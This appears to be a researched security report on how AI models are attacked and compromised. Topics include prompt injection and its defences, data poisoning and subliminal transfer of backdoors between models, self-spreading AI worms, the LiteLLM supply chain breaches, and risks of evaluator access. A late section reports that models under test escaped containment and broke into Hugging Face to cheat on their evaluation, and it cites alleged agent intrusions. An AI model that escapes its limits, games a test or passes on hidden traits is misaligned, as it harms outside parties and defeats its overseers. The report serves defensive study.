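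In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample. According to the same article, OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

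### Training and filtering

Developers can lower the success rate of injections by training a model on documents that contain them and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI generates such attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests, which also use GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, about 18-fold. On attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. These are different measures, but the gap suggests that Astra resists attacks similar to those in its training better than others.

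Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, in which case its size is a poor measure of what the model has learned to resist.

Other defences change the model's input instead of the model itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A filter, often a second language model, can remove suspicious instructions from a document before the main model reads it. The application can also mark or encode outside text to make its origin clearer, or repeat the user's request after it. All of these rely on what a model has learned, so none can guarantee that an attack will fail.

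Safeguards of this kind often make a single attempt much less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of one attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. The benefit can be smaller against a persistent attacker. For Opus 4.6 operating a screen, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them.

A test that uses a fixed list of old attacks can make a filter look much better than it is. In adaptive testing, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Part of the reason, Natanzi and Tang explain, is that an attacker can change a text's wording, script or language without changing its meaning. Filters are still worth using because they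 stop careless attackers and force others to make more attempts, but a bank should not give an agent dangerous powers on the assumption that its filter works.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The other family of defences is meant to limit the harm when an injection succeeds. The simplest is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that repairs a failing test needs to read and run the code, but it does not need the bank's customer records and rarely needs to send data to an unfamiliar website.

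Permissions alone are often too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent has permission to send email, an injection can make it put sensitive data in a plausible email. Blocking this requires knowing where the data came from and who is allowed to see it.

The CaMeL design keeps track of this. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside documents, and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records the origin of every piece of data, and checks each tool call against the owner's rules before carrying it out.

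For the request about urgent emails, the program would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model rate their urgency, and show the user the result. It contains no step for marking anything as read, and text in an advertisement cannot add one. But if the quarantined model reads all the messages together, the advertisement could still cause it to rate the deadline reminder as unimportant, which would make the summary wrong even though the inbox was unchanged. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it offers little protection against an attacker who writes one.

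Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where several agents share the work. On 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL for each agent reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planning model must write its program before anyone has seen the data. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, and an agent cannot easily change its plan when a document contains something unexpected.

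On a separate benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes occurred where one agent passed injected text to another. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so for that model the experiment showed drawbacks but no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model is immune, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested on a large scale. A company that already uses a resistant model is therefore accepting CaMeL's drawbacks in return for protection against attacks that the benchmark did not include. That seems reasonable for an agent that can transfer money, but less so for one that summarises public news.

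The owner can also require a person to approve certain actions. OpenAI tested a rule for when its models should stop and ask, for example before a purchase. In difficult workplace tasks, the rule reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Those tasks relied on ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the results do not show how well the rule would work against an injection. The rule is also text that the model reads, so an attacker could try to override it. Software that blocks the action until the user clicks a button is harder to bypass.

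Approval works only if the owner understands what they are approving. A deceived assistant may describe a harmful action as routine, and an owner who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The owner therefore has to reserve approval for serious actions, but it can be hard to tell in advance which ones those are. Few people would want to confirm every email that their assistant marks as read, but marking an email as read was the harmful action in the case of the missed deadline.

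## How can one AI model compromise another?

A flaw can also reach the bank's assistant from another AI model. The vendor might train the assistant on a larger model's answers, build it on weights that another company released, or let it exchange messages with other agents. In each case, a compromised model could affect the assistant even if no attacker tampered with the vendor's own data or files.

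### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, because generated examples cost less than human ones. They can filter the output first, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data that never mentions it. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune a fresh copy of the model the teacher was made from. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning and all references to the trait were removed.

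*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles text and images, with 100,000 number lists for each teacher. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 39% for students of a cat-hating one. The students had mostly picked up the subject and not the attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. An attacker therefore could not rely on this method to plant a particular opinion.

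In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to infiltration than a harmless liking for cats. They gave teacher models a backdoor with a harmless payload, training them to answer in French whenever a request contained a female name. The students were trained on about 90,000 number lists that contained no names or French. They then answered in French on 23.5% of requests with female names and on none of the others. The teachers did so on 95.5% of requests with female names. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

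Both results depended on training the students on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, not just on the tokens it chose. With the chosen tokens alone, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million lists, and the student answered in French on at most 17.0% of the relevant requests, and on 8.5% at the end of training. A company that trains a student on its own model has these probabilities, but one that buys finished text from someone else usually does not.

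### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher has moved a short distance from that starting point. If the student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data at all, the step cannot lead it away from the teacher's other changes. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's first step as proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is then

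Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

Δ is the change in the teacher's weights, η is the step size, and J describes how the outputs the student copies would respond to small changes in the weights. The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The formula holds even if the copied outputs are unrelated to the trait. When the student adjusts its weights to reproduce some numbers, part of the adjustment repeats whatever else the teacher had learned, because both models started with the same weights.

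The overlap is zero if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs that the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained small image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only the classifiers' answers about handwritten digits. Two convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, but a narrow network of a simpler design passed on about 41% of it.

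Zhang and Chen also stress that the theorem covers one step near the shared start, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed a small network through its whole training. The student never practised reading digits and copied only some spare outputs of a digit-reading teacher, yet it learned to recognise about 55% of digits, where guessing would give 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit reading. The average agreement was only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so the skill came from many very small improvements.

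The theorem does not cover a teacher and student with different starting weights, and in these experiments the effect disappears. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base model improved at letter counting from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% correct. A Nemotron student, from another model family, scored 9.5% after training on the same answers, about the same as before, but reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

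*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In their experiments, an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed shift added to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar shift. The shift affects talk about animals in a meaningful way, but its effect on lists of numbers is meaningless and differs from model to model. When the researchers applied the shifts to OLMo, another open model, it became worse at predicting the number lists that Qwen had written under the same traits. Training a student from a different family on Qwen's odd numbers should therefore not teach it to love cats.

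### How dependable is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider subliminal learning too fragile to be a stable channel. In the language models they tested, it appeared when they trained the student through a medium-sized LoRA adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt.

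Blank and colleagues also found the effect in language models only with LoRA-style training. Calling it an "artifact" still goes a little too far, because Zhang and Chen's small networks show the effect without LoRA, and vendors commonly use LoRA because it is cheap. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight further fine-tuning tasks, although in summarisation a liking for whales almost always transferred and a liking for giraffes never did. It also presents a method that identified and blocked the transfer in its tests without harming the student's performance. A developer worried about subliminal learning could use such a method or choose a teacher from another model family.

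### Poison that an informed filter missed

Rewording the data is another remedy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text destroys the signal. But neither rewording nor a change of model family reliably stops a related attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number lists with everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. They instructed a teacher to answer briefly and to favour a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target. A language model, GPT-5.1-mini, read each remaining answer three times, and they deleted the answer if any reading found the slightest favourable sentiment. Apart from being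 short, the answers that remained looked ordinary.

The researchers next tested defences against the attack. They used GPT-5.1-mini as a filter and told it exactly how the attack worked, which target it promoted and which model had written the answers. Every example was poisoned, but the filter caught only 1.4% to 5.8% of them, depending on the target. One example it caught in the pro-British set was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners". In another defence, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often the trained students named the target as their favourite. The teacher was Gemma-3, a Google model. The first column for each student is a control in which the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

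| Target | GPT-4.1: control | GPT-4.1: informed filter | GPT-4.1: paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini: control | GPT-4.1 mini: informed filter | GPT-4.1 mini: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The model used as the filter had already removed everything it could recognise while the researchers were preparing the poison, so its failure is not very surprising. The result still matters because a real attacker could also screen poison with any filter on the market. Paraphrasing is a more independent test. Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal, which seems to understate a fall from 78% to 24%, but it never fully eliminated the attack's effect. Each figure is based on about 50 questions,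 so differences of about ten points may be due to chance.

They also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples for the same four targets, an advantage no actual defender would have. It sorted examples into the correct one of five groups only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it removed the pro-Stalin bias from GPT-4.1 mini, but the other three targets still came up in 34% to 56% of answers.

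Phantom Transfer does cross model families. Gemma's answers influenced OLMo, Llama and Qwen students as well as the two GPT models. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74%, while students trained on clean data never did. The strength of the effect is hard to predict, though. The same Qwen model named Catholicism only 12% of the time, and the newer Gemma-4 named Reagan 6% of the time. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the signal lies in subtle wording and framing that all large models have learned to associate with the target. This would explain why the signal survives paraphrasing, and why open-ended requests, which leave the teacher more room for expression, produced more effective poisoned data than narrow ones.

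An attacker would need to control much of the dataset. Every example in the main experiments was poisoned, and further tests showed that the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that the number mattered, not the proportion, for backdoors with a distinctive trigger. The difference may be that a faint slant has to compete with the rest of the data. In a version of the attack with a trigger, where mentions of Reagan brought out a preference for Catholicism, half the examples were poisoned. The supplier of a complete set of generated answers could poison that much, and so could anyone who had secretly changed the instructions of the model that wrote them.

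### Descendants of a shared base

A vendor who builds on another company's weights inherits any flaw directly, because its own product starts as a copy. LoRA shows this most clearly. For each large table of weights W₀ in the base model, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are two thin tables that the vendor trains, r is their width and α sets the strength of the addition. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The vendor's training never touches W₀, so a backdoor there can disappear only if the addition happens to cancel it. Training all the weights gives the vendor more power to erase a flaw, although some backdoors survived the clean post-training described earlier.

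A base model can also be a component of a different kind of product. The image generator Qwen-Image uses Qwen3-VL-8B to interpret the user's request. Amjith and colleagues replaced that component with their student models that favoured cats, which had trained only on numbers, and left the rest of the generator unchanged. For requests about a beloved animal, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 16.5 percentage points. Students with a preferred colour, pattern or artistic style raised the share of pictures showing it by at most 0.8 percentage points. The generator therefore inherited only some of the changes in its component, and examining the component alone could not have shown which ones.

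Shared base models also make subliminal learning easier, because it needs a teacher and a student with the same origin. Models from two unconnected vendors meet that condition if both started from the same open model. The copies may not need to be identical. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors carried over between two differently trained versions of OLMo-3, at least in the sense that they helped each version predict the other's text.

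Vendors need not disclose which base model a product uses, so it is hard to tell how many products depend on the same few models. The available measurements mostly concern conventional software. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, examined 854 machine-learning code repositories along with published incidents and research. They found dense clusters of vulnerabilities around certain libraries and model hubs, with no effective way to track problems and pass on fixes. This suggests that fixes to a base model would be slow to reach the models derived from it, but they did not trace any flaw through inherited weights.

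### Messages that copy themselves

Two models that share neither data nor weights can still affect each other while they run, when one's output becomes the other's input. If that output contains a prompt injection that includes an instruction to repeat it, the injection can spread from model to model like a computer worm.

Three studies from 2024 explored this with the models of the time. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a worm named after one that spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and consult them when drafting replies. A malicious email made the assistant copy the email's instructions into its next reply, along with private data from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant could then do the same. The researchers demonstrated the attack on assistants they had set up themselves, using Gemini Pro,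 GPT-4 and LLaVA.

Lee and Tiwari, in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents that divide the work within one application. An instruction hidden in a document travelled from the agent that read it to the agents that handled later steps, so it could reach an agent with the tools the attacker needed. They proposed labelling every message from an agent, which helped mainly when combined with other defences.

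In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents, all running the model LLaVA-1.5, that chatted in random pairs and remembered images. They placed one specially altered image in the memory of one agent. After 27 to 31 rounds of conversation, almost all the agents had received the image and behaved harmfully. Even if the number of infected agents had doubled in every round, reaching a million would have taken 20 rounds. The researchers describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics:

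dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the infected share of the agents, β the chance that an infected agent passes the image on to a healthy partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The 2 appears because only one agent in each pair passes on an image. The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 78% when β is 0.9 and γ is 0.1. A defence can therefore work without stopping every infection, as long as agents recover fast enough. The simulation also favoured the attacker, since an image designed for one model worked on a million copies of it, while real agents run many different models.

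Tests from 2026, such as the multi-agent trials of CaMeL, have used stronger models but shorter chains. For an outbreak to occur, each deceived agent would have to repeat the injected text accurately and send it to enough others. If an agent writes to m others, and each of those obeys and forwards the message with probability p, the message spreads only when m × p is greater than 1. If p were 0.2%, the success rate of single injection attempts against Claude Opus 5, an agent would have to write to more than 500 others. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, 12 would be enough. Both rates probably overstate p, because an attack could count as successful without the agent forwarding anything. These controlled tests are not evidence that a self-copying prompt has spread among agents in everyday use.

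### Models that help to build their successors

AI companies increasingly use their current models to help prepare the next ones. A current model may filter or label the training data, write example answers, grade the new model's answers, or write the software that runs the process. If the current model had a backdoor or a secret loyalty, each of these jobs would give it a chance to pass that flaw on to the new model.

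The evidence is strongest for the step of writing example answers, which is what the teachers in *Subliminal Learning* and *Phantom Transfer* did. Subliminal learning should fail when a company trains its next model from scratch, because that model starts from new weights, but Phantom Transfer did not depend on shared weights. For grading, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists preference labels among the carriers of hidden traits that researchers have identified, so a biased grader could pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. A model that only filters the data can also change what the next model learns by choosing which examples to keep. When Dubiński and colleagues prepared their backdoor data, they kept only the half of the number lists that was most characteristic of the teacher.

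A flaw passed on by accident might fade over several generations. The French-speaking backdoor was about a quarter as strong in the students as in the teachers. If every generation kept a quarter, the third generation would show it on about 1.5% of the relevant requests. This is an extrapolation, because Dubiński and colleagues trained only one generation. It also would not apply if a model deliberately strengthened the flaw in each generation.

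A compromised coding agent could also affect other models through the code it writes. It could leave a mistake in the program that removes suspicious documents from training data, or in the one that checks whether a weights file has changed. Reviewers could spot such a mistake more easily than a slant in a million generated answers, but they have more and more code to read. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from large technology companies that AI wrote 25% to 30% of their new code, and a statement by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that the agent wrote all of his contributions in December 2025. The company figures are older and probably too low by now. They also cover all kinds of code, so they do not measure how much of the filtering, labelling and grading for new models AI does.

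No one has shown this route in practice. The experiments demonstrate individual links under favourable conditions, in which researchers deliberately altered the teacher models and trained the students on little besides the teachers' output. A real successor learns from many sources, and its developers test it as they build it. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this transfer matters in production, where datasets are larger and more varied. They add that real data may overlap in meaning with the hidden behaviour, which could make the transfer stronger.

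## How do suppliers, evaluators and customers widen the attack surface?

A foundation model developer buys training data from other companies, builds with free software that strangers maintain, rents computers from cloud hosts and lets outsiders test its models. An attacker who breaks into one of these organisations can use whatever access it has to the developer. Most of the attacks on training data and weights described so far were laboratory experiments, but real attacks on AI suppliers happened repeatedly in 2026, and victims and investigators have published a good deal about them.

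### From a security scanner to a data supplier

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models in one format. A company can also run it as a gateway for all its requests. The bank might use it to switch between its coding assistant and a rival model. *Three’s a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments Wiz has data on.

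The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check software for known security flaws. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a compromised version of Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). LiteLLM's build system, which tests the code and publishes new versions, installed it automatically. The scanner could read the keys for publishing LiteLLM, so the attackers obtained them.

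They used the keys to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers get Python libraries. These versions collected passwords and access keys, including keys to cloud accounts and AI services, from the machines that ran them. An outside company was the first to report the problem to PyPI, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

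Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in the build system of LiteLLM, the company they run. All the steps shared one environment, the publishing keys were permanent and visible to every step, and nobody had *pinned* Trivy (fixed the exact version to install). Correcting any one of these would probably have stopped the attack. Customers who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM did not receive the malicious ones. But some companies were exposed without having chosen LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it as a component.

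SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) date the LiteLLM attack to 27 March. That is probably a mistake, because Wiz and LiteLLM's official notice, *Security Update* (2026), both give 24 March, and LiteLLM updated the notice on the 27th. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says they were available for at least two hours. LiteLLM advised anyone who installed the library during a period of more than five hours that day to check their systems, and a careful customer would use that longer period.

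### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. By 1 April Mercor had confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls it the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

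The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The Next Web writes that Mercor found a breach of that size, but Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* says the company had not confirmed the size of the leak or that the data was genuine. It was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, since a different group had attacked LiteLLM.

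The customers' exposure is even less certain. Nolan cites unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some of their datasets and details of secret AI projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor because of this possible exposure. A spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over contractors' personal data and disputes the claims.

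Mercor's statements and the claims by Lapsus$ concern confidentiality, and neither describes altered training data. Still, someone who learned how a developer selects and labels its data could design poisoned examples that look normal to the developer. An intruder who could edit the data before delivery could poison it without posing as a contractor. A developer could check for edits by comparing the data it received with copies from before the breach, but only if someone had kept those copies safe.

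### How many other victims?

In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of the data stolen through LiteLLM. It held 433,909 files, and Hudson Rock traced 118,829 records from automated build systems to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. Another company, CloudSEK, arrived at about 2,500 organisations using a separate dataset.

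SC Media's headline, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), claims more than the evidence shows. CloudSEK, quoted in CPO Magazine, warns that its figures reconstruct who was exposed and do not prove that attackers got into every organisation listed. Some may have changed their keys before anybody used them. The figure could also be too low, because many of the stolen files contain passwords with no sign of whose they are. Even files that name a company can be misleading. An email address in one file suggested that it belonged to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but server details pointed to a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

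### A key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM began to sign its releases and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Attackers still published another malicious version in October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM mistakenly published a settings file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company soon noticed, removed the file from view and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories. The agents had needed a token only to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given them one with the owner's full powers. The principle of least privilege is meant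 to prevent this kind of excess access.

The new safeguards didn't stop an attacker with those powers. A few days before the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that two engineers could release urgent fixes. But Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. The attacker made the official process build from a malicious copy of the project, so the malware carried a genuine signature.

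Wiz found that the malicious version of LiteLLM was downloaded about 49,000 times (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). One company's build system may install the library hundreds of times a day, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

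| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A compromised scanner | A key exposed in May |
| Time from there to the malicious release | 5 days | 147 days |
| How long PyPI offered the malicious version | About 40 minutes, or at least two hours according to Sonatype | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM's public container images (ready-to-run packages of the software) | Unaffected | Compromised for about two and a half hours |
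| Estimated scale | About 2,500 organisations exposed | About 49,000 downloads |
| Publicly confirmed victims | Mercor was the first | None by 26 October |

The two attacks have more in common than the table shows. Open Source For You quotes CloudSEK as saying that the March attack also traced back to a single token that nobody had revoked. Different people may have carried them out, though. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, while the October attacker is still unidentified.

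Customers cannot assume that an installation method that was safe in one attack will be safe in the next. The official container image was the safe way to install LiteLLM in March, but in October the image labelled "latest" contained malware. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that only the private images for paying enterprise customers were unaffected.

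### When everyone uses the same supplier

The Next Web lists Google as a client of Mercor too, along with Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose four developers each buy data from a separate supplier, and each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The 2% is only an illustration. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all four developers are hit in the same year is

0.02⁴ = 0.00000016, or 0.000016%.

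If they share one supplier with the same 2% risk, the chance is 2%, which is 125,000 times as high.

The average number of developers hit is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 a year, whether or not they share a supplier. Sharing lowers the chance that at least one is hit from 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8% to 2%. A single large supplier might also afford better security than four small ones. But its failures affect all four developers at once, so the bank could not avoid the damage by switching to a rival's model.

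The figure for separate suppliers also depends heavily on their breaches being independent, which the LiteLLM case makes doubtful. Four data suppliers might all use the same free library. If about half of each one's 2% risk came from that library and half from its own mistakes, the chance of all four being breached together would be about 1%. That is half the risk of a breach at a single supplier, whereas with independent breaches it would be 125,000 times lower. A developer therefore needs to know what software its suppliers run, and many suppliers may not know this themselves.

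A shared gateway such as LiteLLM is an especially valuable target because it holds the keys to several AI services and carries the requests to them. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* describes two serious flaws that the security company Check Point found in it. One allowed a user with minimal permissions to take over the gateway, and the other could send its requests to an attacker's server. The attacker could presumably then change the answers as well as read the requests, so the bank's programmers might receive insecure code even though the model had written secure code.

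LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9. A customer who pinned version 1.82.6 in March, as LiteLLM recommended, was safe from the malicious releases but would have missed these fixes by staying on that version. LiteLLM itself plans to wait for a short period before adopting a new version of any outside component. That gives others time to discover malware, but it also leaves known flaws in place a little longer.

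### When a test reaches the outside world

Developers measure how well a model can hack by giving it hacking tasks in a closed environment. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during such a test, when models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that, to measure the full extent of the models' abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The models broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

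The intrusion reached internal datasets, service credentials and several groups of servers. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* says Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still investigating whether anyone had taken customers' or partners' data. The company analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, which gives its finding about tampering some weight. For more assurance, a vendor could compare its downloaded model with a hash that the model's developer had recorded elsewhere before the break-in. A hash stored on Hugging Face would be weaker evidence, because an intruder who could replace a model might also be able to replace its hash.

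Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That distinguishes the case from an ordinary attack, but Hugging Face still had to investigate the intrusion. The test environment had also put outsiders at risk who had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups against five AI companies, lists several later cases drawn from press reports. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall around the State of Georgia's vote counts. The reports attribute the first two incidents to OpenAI's models and the last two to Anthropic's.

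These are plaintiffs' allegations, and they differ in seriousness. Getting past a paywall to read vote counts is less serious than changing them, and the plaintiffs allege only an attempt on the library. The list also doesn't separate agents under test from agents doing ordinary work, so it can't be used to estimate how often tests go wrong. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July escape until days later. If so, both the monitoring and the barriers around the test were weak, and stronger barriers alone would not be enough.

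### Letting evaluators in

Developers cannot solve this by doing all the testing themselves, because they have an interest in favorable results and their own testers might not be free to look for a change an executive had secretly ordered. Outside evaluators and regulators are better placed to find such a change, but they need access, and an attacker can target every account, copy or connection that provides it.

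If a developer gives access to five outside organisations, each with an independent 2% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%. If the same few specialists also evaluate several developers' models, an intruder in one evaluator's systems might reach all of those models.

How much an intruder gains depends on what the evaluator has received. The table is inferred from the attacks described earlier, not measured.

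| What the evaluator receives | What they can check | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The product as customers see it | Its visible behaviour | Little that a customer lacks |
| Answers from the model with its filters off | The most harmful things it can do | A tool for attacks on others |
| Measurements of the model's internal activity | Possible signs of behaviour that the answers do not reveal | Help in designing inputs that defeat its safety rules |
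| A copy of the weights | All of the above, and how the model changes with further training | The model itself |
| Training data and records | Where a hidden change might have entered | Knowledge of the filters and suppliers |

Access to the public product is therefore the safest to grant, but it reveals the least about a hidden change.

One way to ease the conflict is for the developer to keep the weights on its own machines and let the evaluator run tests there, taking away only the results. RAND's report on protecting weights suggests a similar arrangement for a developer's own staff. The evaluator's account can expire when the test ends, and both sides can log what the evaluator did. After March, LiteLLM adopted similar measures for its build system, with separate environments for testing and publishing, and credentials that expire. Dangerous tests also need to be separated from the outside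 world, and someone other than the team running the test should check that the separation works.

This arrangement protects the weights but gives the developer more control over the evaluation. A dishonest developer could submit a clean version of the model for testing and sell a different one. The evaluator can record a hash of the weights it tested, so that an inspector can later check that the servers are running the same file. The developer might also see the test questions and train its next model on them. Specialised hardware can run a test while hiding the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, but both sides then have to trust the hardware maker, which adds another supplier to the chain.

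### What is worth keeping secret?

A developer could also try to protect itself by revealing less about its suppliers, tests and any break-ins. Some secrets deserve protection, because a thief can use a password or a model's weights directly, and Graf and colleagues pointed out that attackers can test poisoned data against published data filters in advance.

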